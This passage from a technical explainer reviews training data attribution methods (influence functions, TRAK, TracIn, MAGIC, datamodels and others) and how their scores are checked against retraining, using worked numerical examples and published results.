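For a network the size of the pneumonia detector, the Hessian would have about 48 trillion entries. That is too large to invert, but the formula requires only the product of the inverse and one gradient. Koh and Liang calculate this product once for each query, the prediction they want to explain, and then combine it with the gradient of each training example.

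They find the product through a series. For an ordinary number *a* between 0 and 2,

1/*a* = 1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)³ + …

If *a* is 0.5, the terms are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. The same series works for a suitably scaled Hessian. Each new term requires multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which can be done without writing the Hessian down, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. To save more time, Koh and Liang estimate each multiplication from one randomly chosen training example.

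The series converges slowly where the loss is nearly flat. If *a* is 0.01, the series should sum to 100, but its first hundred terms add up to only about 63. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping early has roughly the same effect as adding curvature that the loss doesn't have. This distorts the flat directions most, and their experiments show that good influence scores depend on those directions. It can take thousands of terms to get them right.

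A faster approach, EK-FAC, makes assumptions about the Hessian's structure. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, it handles each layer of the network separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian by combining two small tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, but the two tables have only a million each. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along the main directions of the combined table. These assumptions make the calculation feasible for language models with billions of parameters, but they hold only approximately, and more computing power does not remove the error they cause.

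Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches, using EK-FAC to speed up the series, which then usually converges in fewer than 200 steps. They tested the scores by retraining models on random halves of the training data. For an image network, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.25 with EK-FAC alone, and 0.6 with the combined method when scores were averaged over several trained models. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) also found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on small language models, and the one that left out the Hessian was consistently the weakest.

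Even the fastest of these methods has to compute a gradient for every training example it considers, so searching a whole dataset takes another full pass through the training data.

Neural network training often stops before the parameters reach a minimum of the loss. The loss may even curve downwards in some directions, and the formula then no longer gives a sensible distance. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. This makes the inverse usable, though researchers disagree about how closely the result still matches retraining.

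### Checking the estimates on handwritten digits

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with retraining on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images and picked a test digit that it got wrong. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that digit, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The series also worked with ten repeats of 5,000 random draws, or 50,000 draws in total, fewer than the number of training images. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

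They also tried a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, that violated the assumptions. It had not settled after 500,000 training steps and its loss was not bowl-shaped, so they used damping. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. The network had only 2,616 parameters. After removing an image, the researchers also continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting afresh, which can lead a network to a different solution. The test therefore left out that source of variation.

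The smoothness of the loss also mattered. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, to tell images of ones from images of sevens. The formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing training images. When they replaced the corner with a smooth curve in the influence calculation, without changing the trained model, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

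### Two models that recognise the same fish

Two models trained on the same dataset can make the same prediction because of different training examples. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One model was Inception v3, a large image network, and they trained only its top layer on these photographs. The other was an SVM that compares images by the distance between their pixel values. Both correctly classified a test photograph of a clownfish.

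For the SVM, a training image's influence fell with its pixel distance from the test image, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish images mostly helped the prediction, and nearby dog images mostly harmed it. For the Inception network, influence depended much less on pixel distance. Its two most helpful images showed that it had learned the distinctive look of clownfish, while the SVM's most helpful images resembled the test image only superficially. Some of the Inception network's most helpful images were dogs, presumably because it learned from them which features indicate that an image is not a fish.

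Koh and Liang also used the scores to choose which training images to alter. A variant of the formula estimates how changing a training image's pixels would affect the test loss. They used it to make changes too slight for a person to see, then retrained the network's top layer. The network had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 335 of those (57%), they could reverse the prediction by altering one training image out of 1,800. By altering ten, they could reverse all but one. They made a separate attack for each test image, and the attack might be harder with more training data. Still, because they retrained the model each time, this is strong evidence that the examples they chose using the scores could change the prediction.

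### Looking for wrong labels

Influence can also help people find mistakes in a dataset. An example's influence on itself estimates how much worse the model would do on that example if it had never seen it. An example is worth checking if the model can predict it only after training on it. In the calculation with ten numbers, an example's influence on itself is the square of the gradient, which is 81 for the number 13 and 1 for a number 3.

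Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 emails from the company Enron, each labelled as spam or not. They reversed the labels of a random 10% and simulated a reviewer who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong label. The reviewer needed fewer checks to repair the dataset when starting with the emails whose inclusion in training most affected the model's loss on those same emails than when starting with the highest training loss or going in random order. They repeated this with 40 different sets of reversed labels.

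An email's influence on itself can reveal a wrong label that its training loss does not. If a mislabelled email contains rare words, a model can fit the wrong label by adjusting the weights of those words. The email's training loss is then low, but its influence on itself is still high because few other emails constrain those weights.

Systematic mistakes are harder to find than random ones, however. If Mount Sinai's looser pneumonia labels are wrong, many of them are wrong in the same way. Removing any one of them changes the prediction little because the others have the same effect, so none of them stands out.

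### Similar examples and influential examples

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to show the training examples that most resemble the case. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the basic version, which finds the nearest neighbour in the training data and gives its label as the justification. A slightly more detailed version reports how the labels are distributed among several neighbours. People find this natural because they often reason from past cases, but they need to understand why two cases count as similar.

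The measure of similarity determines whether an explanation based on similar training examples has anything to do with the model. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, ranked training examples by similarity for a trained model and again for a model with random parameters. Measures that compared raw inputs, such as pixels, gave identical rankings for both models because the calculation doesn't use the model. A measure based on the network's last hidden layer, which holds its internal description of the input just before the answer, gave different rankings.

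Even this second measure doesn't identify causes. It would find neighbours just as readily in a collection of photographs that the network never saw.

Prototypes have a similar limitation. In *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020) argue for networks that explain a prediction by its similarity to prototypes taken from the training set. Such a network can also mark the matching regions of the images and flag a case that resembles no prototype. The prototypes show which cases the network compares the input with, but not which training examples shaped how it makes that comparison.

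Koh and Liang showed that a training example can resemble a test example and still make the model's prediction on it worse. They trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s. For one test image of a 7, the training set contained other 7s whose removal would have made the model more confident of the right answer. A measure that multiplies the pixels of two images and adds up the results cannot detect these harmful 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so every training 7 looks helpful and every training 1 looks harmful.

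The inverse Hessian can change whether a training image counts as helping or harming a prediction, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose the two pixels usually have ink together, so that the Hessian has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The test image has ink values of 1 and 0.2, and a training image with the same label has 0.2 and 1. Multiplying them directly gives 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, which suggests that the training image helps. With the inverse Hessian in between, the result is −1.2, so it harms. The sign changes because the inverse Hessian gives more weight to differences between pixels that usually go together, and these two images differ in opposite directions.

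In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) took 100 test digits and, for each one, removed one training image, retrained the model and recorded the change in the test loss. Removing the image with the most helpful influence changed the loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.0024, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The nearest neighbours had some effect, as expected, because similar examples often push the parameters in similar directions.

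### Why outliers fill the top of the list

Influence scores come closer than similarity to measuring what caused a prediction, but the most influential examples often explain it poorly. When Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test digits, they got only 2,704 different images. On average, the model gave the correct labels of these images a probability of 0.168. So the same images, most of which the model got wrong, served as explanations for thousands of unrelated predictions.

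This happens because the formula multiplies by the gradient of the training loss, which is large when the model makes a large error. In the logistic model of the X-ray marker, a sick patient with an estimated probability of 0.1 has a gradient of −0.9 for the marker's weight, while one with 0.99 has a gradient of −0.01. The first patient has ninety times the influence of the second, whatever the query. In the calculation with ten numbers, 13 likewise has nine times the influence of a 3 on every test value. The number 13 does move the mean more than any other, so the estimate isn't at fault. But a reader who asks why the model made a particular prediction learns little from an example that affects all predictions.

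Barshan and colleagues therefore divide each example's influence by the size of the change it causes in the parameters. This relative influence favours examples that affect the query without affecting much else. The most helpful images for the 10,000 digits then included 8,582 different ones, with an average probability of 0.929. In the test with 100 digits, removing the top image changed the parameters only a tenth as much as before, but still changed the test loss by 0.0084. In a model that guesses the language of a surname, ordinary influence matched the Russian name Vasyukov with Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as Nasikan and Bakai, while relative influence picked out names like Gasyukov and Tzarakov.

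Hanawa and colleagues went further and compared only the directions of the two gradients, ignoring their lengths and the Hessian. On average, the top-ranked training example had the same label as the prediction 99.6% of the time with their measure and 37.2% with ordinary influence functions. They treat a matching label as a minimum requirement for an explanation that users will find plausible. But it is not a good test of whether an example caused the prediction, because a method that always passed it could never rank first the dog image that helped the Inception network to recognise a fish.

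Ignoring gradient length can also favor sentence fragments. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length so that outliers wouldn't dominate their language-model scores. For factual queries, 22% of the top results were then fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date. The researchers attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight when there is little other text around it.

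Outliers are sometimes what a reader needs to see. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) found that several methods kept returning the same ambiguous images, but they argue that an ambiguous training image can be a good explanation for an equally ambiguous query. In *AIDE* (2024), the same team tested what happens when a method suppresses outliers. They added 110 French messages, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as not spam, to a collection of text messages that contained no French. The retrained model learned to treat French as a sign of spam, so the added messages should be among the causes when it classifies a new French message.

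Ordinary influence functions found the relevant training examples. Of the examples they ranked as supporting the prediction, 93% were French spam, and of those they ranked as opposing it, 91% were French messages labelled as not spam. With relative influence, which corrects for outliers, the figures were 59% and 25%. The French messages that broke the rule had a high loss because they contradicted the majority, so the correction removed many of the examples that mattered.

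### Choosing examples for a person to read

Nematov and colleagues' method, AIDE, keeps the influence scores but changes how it uses them to select a few examples for a person to look at. It first sorts the examples into four groups by their label and the direction of their influence.

| | Label matches the prediction | Opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Influence supports the prediction | Support | Support by contrast |
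| Influence opposes the prediction | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

If a model classifies a photograph as a dog, the support group contains training images of dogs that made this answer more likely. The support by contrast group contains images of fish that also made it more likely, by showing the model what a fish looks like. The oppose group contains images of fish that made the answer "fish" more likely, and the oppose by contrast group contains images of dogs so unlike the photograph that they made "dog" less likely. An ordinary list of top supporters mixes the first two groups and leaves out the other two.

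AIDE shows different groups of training examples depending on what a person wants to know. If the prediction is right and they want to understand it, AIDE shows the "support" and "support by contrast" groups. For an ambiguous case, it shows the "support" and "oppose" groups so the person can compare the evidence for each answer. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups.

Within each group, AIDE first discards examples whose influence is not unusually large. From the rest it chooses a small set that maximises

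sum of (0.2 × influence + 0.8 × similarity to the query) + 0.5 × variety

where influence is its size regardless of sign. Similarity compares the model's internal descriptions of the two examples, and variety is one minus the average similarity among the chosen examples. AIDE builds the set one example at a time, always adding the one that raises the total most. An outlier can still get in, but it now has to resemble the query. The variety term stops the set from filling up with near copies of one message.

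One of the researchers' queries was a joke predicting that there will be thousands of tattooed old ladies in forty years. The model correctly labelled it as spam, although it doesn't look like spam. The supporting examples were other jokes and sayings labelled as spam, while the opposing ones were ordinary personal messages. This suggests that whoever labelled the collection treated such sayings as spam, which the query alone doesn't reveal. Confirming this would require asking the people who assigned the labels.

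AIDE also did well at finding the planted rules. For the French messages, it scored 99% on supporting examples and 90% on opposing ones. Its advantage was larger for a second rule, that short messages with a question mark are spam. There it found 88% of supporting examples correctly, compared with 52% for ordinary influence functions. But these results probably overstate how well AIDE finds the examples that affected a prediction. The researchers chose the weights in the formula by trial and error, and similarity has four times the weight of influence. French messages resemble one another, so a search for similar messages would find many of them even if they had not affected the prediction.

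Nematov and colleagues also showed AIDE's explanations to 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors. All agreed that the contrast between groups improved their understanding. For a correct prediction, 88% of the more experienced participants and 87% of the less experienced said the explanation helped them understand it. For a wrong prediction, where they had four groups to study, the figures were 88% and 67%. The study did not compare AIDE with a simpler list or test whether participants could predict what the model would do next, so it shows only that they felt they understood.

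## Testing whether the examples found are the real causes

An influence score predicts how a model would change if it were retrained without a particular training example. Researchers can check the score by removing the example and retraining the model. Koh and Liang's scores did well in this test on a small image network. Scores for larger networks have often done much worse, and researchers disagree about whether the scores or the tests are at fault.

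### How researchers check the scores

The simplest check is to remove one example and retrain the model (leave-one-out retraining), either from scratch or, to save time, from the trained parameters. In a large dataset, the effect of removing one example may be too small to detect.

Many recent studies therefore remove many examples at once and calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe the steps:

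1. Draw random subsets of the training set, each missing the same share of the examples, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. Predict each of these losses by adding up the estimated effects of the missing examples.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. Researchers usually average the score over many queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) used 300 retrained models for each share of the data it removed, so the test takes a lot of computation even for small networks.

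The LDS doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. If a method predicts changes in loss of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 for three subsets, and the actual changes are 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01, the LDS is a perfect 1, even though the predictions are five to twenty times too large. The LDS is also based on predictions about random groups of training examples, while a person reading an explanation sees only the few examples at the top of a list. A method could rank the groups well and still put the wrong example first.

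### Why the formula can fail in a deep network

The influence formula applies to a model at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the difference between the formula's estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

One part of the formula's error arises because many settings of the parameters can fit the data equally well when a network has more parameters than training examples. Training from scratch may lead to a different setting from the one near the trained model, but the formula only describes the area around the trained model. Another part comes from damping, the small number that researchers add to make the Hessian usable. Damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters, so the formula underestimates how far retraining would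 move them.

Unfinished training causes a less obvious problem, because the test then mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. The model that learns one number from ten predicts 4 when fully trained on all ten, and 3 when fully trained without the number 13. Suppose training stops early, when the prediction has reached 3.5. If we then remove 13 and train to the end, the prediction falls to 3, a change of −0.5. That change combines −1 from removing the number with +0.5 from training for longer, since training to the end with all ten numbers would have raised the prediction to 4.

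The remaining parts are errors in the calculation, which arise because the formula approximates a curved relationship with a straight line (linearisation) and usually uses an approximate inverse of the Hessian.

Training is also partly random, because most networks start from random parameters and see the examples in a random order. Ilyas and Engstrom write the expected error of any prediction about a retrained model as

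average squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

A better method can reduce only the first term. Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.1 across training runs, and removing a training image changes the loss by 0.001 on average. We would have to average about 20,000 runs with the image and 20,000 without it just to reduce the uncertainty to the size of the effect.

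### Fragile estimates

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how often these problems matter. They began with a network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. The network was small enough for them to calculate the Hessian exactly, so no error could come from approximating it. When they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining. Without weight decay, the correlation was 0.508. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

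They then moved to larger networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each network they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. The table shows the correlations between estimated and actual effects for these networks, which were all trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
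|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's small network | 0.95 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The deeper networks generally did worse, but each figure comes from a single test image, and results vary widely between images. For the small network on MNIST, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Weight decay did not always help. VGG13's correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.67 with it and 0.79 without it.

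The small network's estimates were much better for the training images with the highest scores than for those with low scores. This is partly reassuring, since an explanation usually shows only the highest-scoring images. But if the formula wrongly gives an important image a low score, the explanation will usually leave it out.

The results were worst for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. For two test images, all the correlations were below 0.15. These correlations are weak evidence about the formula because the test was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through all the photographs, its loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of one photograph in 1.2 million. Basu and colleagues doubted that removing one image could give a reliable answer at this scale, and suggested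 removing groups.

### A different question from leave-one-out retraining

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts of the mismatch in networks for images, text and tables of data. The calculation errors were small. Most of the mismatch came from the lack of a single lowest point, the damping and the unfinished training. They concluded that the formula gave fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity from the one people thought they were estimating.

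The question starts from the trained model. Suppose we raise its loss on one training example *z*, while keeping its predictions on the training set close to what they are now and its parameters close to their current values. How does its output for the query change? In symbols, the new parameters are those that minimise

mismatch with the trained model's predictions − (1/*n*) × loss on *z* + penalty for moving the parameters

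Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function. Its first term replaces the original training loss, so the trained model counts as the best starting point even if its training was unfinished. In the example where training stopped at 3.5, with no penalty for moving, this procedure lowers the prediction by about 1.06, compared with 0.95 under the influence formula and 0.5 when training continues without the number 13.

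Bae and colleagues tested this on MNIST by removing 20 random training examples one at a time. For a simple network with two hidden layers, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.99 with the new procedure. For a deeper network, ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. LeNet's correlation with the new procedure was only 0.52, so the new question does not fully account for the influence estimates. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they did not find that depth had a strong effect.

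Influence scores still show which training examples are tied to the query in the trained model, in the sense that the model could not get them wrong without also changing its answer to the query. This is useful for finding mislabelled examples. But it is weaker than an etiological explanation, because it concerns the trained model and not how the model came to be. We could even compute a score for a photograph that the model never saw. To find out whether a COVID-19 detector would have used the marker if certain images had been missing, we need to know what retraining without them would produce, and for deep networks a high influence score is poor evidence of that.

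### Duplicates and groups

Even perfect leave-one-out results can mislead. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a sentence that gives the year a bridge opened, and either copy is enough to teach a language model the year. Removing one copy leaves the model's probability for the right year at 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0.1.

Removing either copy of the sentence alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. Each copy therefore gets a score of 0. Adding the scores predicts that removing both copies will also change nothing, but removing both lowers the probability of the answer by 0.8. A reader relying on the scores would wrongly conclude that the sentence had no part in the answer.

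Scores can also overstate the combined effect of several examples. Suppose one sentence names the bridge's designer, another gives the designer's birthplace, and the model needs both to say where the bridge's designer was born. If removing either sentence lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, each gets a score of 0.8. The two scores add up to 1.6, twice the actual fall.

One remedy is to average an example's effect over many different subsets of the data. If each copy of the bridge sentence has a 50% chance of being in a subset, adding one copy raises the probability by 0.8 when the other is missing and by nothing when it is present, an average of 0.4. Data Shapley, which averages an example's contribution over subsets of different sizes, also gives each copy 0.4. But the average depends on how much data we remove. If each subset leaves out only 1% of the examples, the other copy is rarely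 missing and the score falls to 0.008.

For the same reason, a high LDS does not guarantee that a method has found the causes of a prediction. When each subset leaves out 1% of the examples, both copies of a duplicated example are missing from only about one subset in 10,000, so a test with 300 retrained models will almost certainly include no such subset. A method could get a nearly perfect LDS and still give both copies a score of 0. Testing with random halves of the data would catch this, because both copies would be missing from about a quarter of the subsets.

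Real datasets have many examples that are nearly identical in the features that matter, such as the COVID-19 images with the telltale marker. We have to estimate the combined effect of such images on the model.

Researchers usually estimate the effect of a group of training examples by adding up their scores. This often works well for logistic regression and similar models. In neural networks, Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples, and that the results of retraining from scratch also differed more from those of retraining the existing model.

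Testing every group of images is impossible, because the COVID-19 dataset has about 6.3 billion pairs alone. Someone has to propose a group first, such as all the images with the same style of marker, and then test it by retraining the model.

### Learning the scores from retrained models

Researchers have developed several alternatives to the influence formula. They differ in what they require and in where the cost falls.

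| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Many models trained on random subsets | The training runs |
| TRAK | Several trained models or checkpoints | A gradient for every training example in each one |
| TracIn | Checkpoints from one training run | A gradient for every training example at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints from one training run | Gradients and estimates of curvature for several stages of training |
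| MAGIC | A training run that someone can repeat exactly | Three to five times the cost of training, for each query |
| Bayesian influence functions | The trained model | The loss on every example at many nearby parameter settings |

Datamodels, which Ilyas and other researchers proposed in 2022, learn the scores from experiments. As Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *dattri-LLM*, such methods fit a simple model to the results of many training runs. The researchers train on random subsets, record the output for the query each time, and fit

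predicted output = constant + sum of the scores of the examples in the subset

The result needs no Hessian and no assumption about where training ended. But for CIFAR-10 the sum has 50,000 unknown scores, one for each training image, so estimating them takes a very large number of training runs.

Datamodels also assume that the effects of training examples add up. If we fit one to the two copies of the bridge sentence using random halves, the scores now show that the copies matter, but the predicted probabilities are wrong. They are 1.1 with both copies, 0.7 with one and 0.3 with neither, while the true probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

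In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) describe datamodels as an "oracle" for the LDS, because a datamodel is fitted to the same kind of data that the LDS uses as its test. Their own method, TRAK, is designed to produce similar scores from far fewer models. It treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which turns the problem into something like logistic regression. It then multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix to compress it from millions of numbers to a much shorter list. A formula that estimates the effect of leaving out one example gives the scores, which TRAK averages over several independently trained models. Using models whose training stopped early, or several checkpoints from the same run, saves time.

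*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) mathematically analyses the error from each step of TRAK. The formula for leaving out one example adds almost no error. Treating the network as linear adds a lot, but the scores can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can make the scores fail even at this. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they do not show what happens in most large networks.

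### Following the training run

The other way to avoid assumptions about the end of training is to examine what happened during it. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts from the fact that a training step on one example also changes the model's loss on others. If the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, a step that lowers one will lower the other. TracIn therefore adds up, over the saved checkpoints,

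step size × (gradient of the query's loss) × (gradient of the training example's loss)

TracIn needs no Hessian, but it counts only each step's immediate effect and ignores how later steps change that effect. In the example with ten numbers, suppose training uses all the numbers in every step, with a step size of 0.1. If something shifts the prediction early on, each later step removes a tenth of what remains of that shift, because training pulls the prediction back toward the mean. After ten later steps, 35% of the shift is left.

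Unrolling methods take these later steps into account. They multiply the original shift by a factor for each step that followed:

1 − step size × curvature

With many parameters, the curvature is the Hessian at that step. Later training soon erases the shift in directions where the loss curves sharply, but the shift lasts in flat directions. Keeping the Hessian for every step would be impractical, so SOURCE, a 2024 method by Bae and colleagues, divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each.

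MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, works backwards through the training run without approximating the steps. At each step, it calculates how the weight of each example in the batch affected the query's loss, then how sensitive that loss was to the parameters one step earlier. Adding up an example's contributions across all steps gives the exact rate at which the query's loss changes with that example's weight.

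To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that training on the same examples always produced the same model. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the best existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage TRAK and EK-FAC, which are designed to predict an average over many runs, not the result of one fixed run. Even so, a score close to 1 shows that it is possible to predict how removing small random groups of training examples will affect a deep network.

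MAGIC's scores are exact for tiny changes in weight, but not necessarily for removal. In the fully trained model of ten numbers, MAGIC would overestimate the effect of removing 13, just as the influence formula does. The error usually grows as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom's scores declined as they removed up to 20% of the examples, and Chen and colleagues got 0.91 on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed but 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model they fine-tuned on children's stories, the score stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

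MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, in which a small change in an example's weight causes a small and regular change in the result. Many standard procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found they could avoid this problem by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the partly trained model as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

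The other obstacle is computing time. MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor for one CIFAR-10 query, which is much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. But it has to go through the training run again for each query, so 500 queries would take about 125 hours, while the time TRAK and EK-FAC need hardly rises.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this computation by combining queries. One backward pass can process a weighted mixture of queries, and a suitable set of mixtures provides information about each query. With 100 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, their best method for this purpose, SPELL, reached an LDS of 0.45. A second method, MAGE, reproduced the full table of exact scores much more closely, with an overall error of 16% compared with SPELL's 78%, but its LDS was only 0.34. The two measures rank the methods differently because the overall error mostly reflects the queries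 with the largest scores, while the LDS counts every query equally.

### When the formula and the training procedure differ

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources of error in unrolling. Most unrolling formulas assume that each update is the step size times the gradient. Developers of modern models mostly use AdamW, which carries over part of the previous steps and scales the step for each parameter separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and tested both versions by removing an example from a single training step and rerunning the rest of training.

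For the language model GPT-2, the new formula raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the smallest step size tested. For the billion-parameter model Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Larger step sizes gave worse results. At the largest, the correlation was 0.28 for Llama even with the new formula, and 0.09 for an image network trained on MNIST.

Once the formula matched the update rule, most of the remaining error came from linearisation. Each training step adds a small error, with larger steps adding larger errors. These errors build up until the end of training, so the effects of examples from early in training are the hardest to estimate. This limitation matters more if Saphra is right that early events can determine how a model turns out. Deng and colleagues found a way to estimate the size of the error without retraining, and their estimates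 had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. An explanation could use these estimates to mark the scores that a reader should not trust.

### Replacing the Hessian with nearby models

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian in another way. They let the trained parameters wander by taking training steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls them back toward where they started. At each stop they record the loss on every training example and on the query. The influence of a training example *z* is then

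influence = −covariance(loss on *z*, loss on the query)

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the covariance is positive and *z* helps with the query. For models whose loss has a single lowest point, the result is close to that of the ordinary influence formula. In the example with ten numbers and no penalty, this method predicts that removing 13 changes the test loss by −1.795, compared with −1.8 from the influence formula.

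On CIFAR-10, the method's LDS matched that of EK-FAC to within the margin of error, and was slightly better when the researchers used fewer training images. Both beat TRAK and a simple comparison of gradients. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network, but the new method is faster on larger models. On the largest language models tested, with 400 training passages and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues did not have the resources to retrain models of that size to check the scores, so the method's accuracy on them is uncertain. On a small language model that they did retrain, their method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of exploring the nearby parameter settings properly.

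### How far the methods agree

When retraining takes too much computation, agreement between different methods might seem somewhat reassuring. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples on 35 fine-tuned language models. Some methods used gradients, with or without the Hessian. Others compared the model's internal states, the output of separate text-comparison models, or the words two passages shared.

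The rankings from different kinds of method had little in common, with a negligible rank correlation between gradient methods and text-comparison models. Even methods of the same kind agreed only moderately on the full ranking. The pattern was similar across model sizes and families, so an unusual model is unlikely to explain it.

Schoenegger and Roth also used an easier test of whether one method's scores can predict which of two training examples another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Across kinds, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and text-comparison models. The test is lenient because it fits a separate rule for each query and the rule may reverse the scores, so a method that ranked everything in the opposite order to another would count as a perfect predictor of it.

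Some of the disagreement arises because the methods relate examples in different ways. When the researchers read examples from the lists, they found that word overlap often matched passages because they contained the same standard instructions, while gradient methods more often matched passages that called for the same kind of response. Only the gradient methods are designed to estimate the effect of training on an example.

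The study did not include retraining, so it cannot establish which methods are right, but it shows that the choice of method can determine which examples appear in an explanation. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the claim they want to make.

If the model is small enough to retrain, a person who has to rely on a particular list of examples can test it by removing those examples as a group, retraining, and comparing the change in the query's loss with the changes after removing random groups of the same size. If removing the listed group makes no more difference than removing the random ones, either the listed examples had little to do with the prediction or other examples in the dataset can take their place.

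## Finding dataset bias through features that training examples share

To explain a prediction from a list of influential training examples, the reader has to find what the examples have in common. Twenty X-rays might all show cloudy lungs, come from one hospital and have the same marker in the corner, and the list does not show which of these features the model learned from. The three main ways to find shared features are to count features across the whole dataset, read the influential examples, or compute which parts of those examples made them influential.

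### Counting how features go with labels

Counting requires only the dataset. Suppose two hospitals supply 10,000 X-rays, and each hospital prints its own tag on its images.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total | Pneumonia rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Hospital B | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 | 5% |
| Both | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 | 14% |

A random patient has a 14% chance of pneumonia, but a patient whose image has A's tag has a 50% chance. We can measure how well a model could predict pneumonia from the tag alone by calculating the model's AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, counting ties as half.

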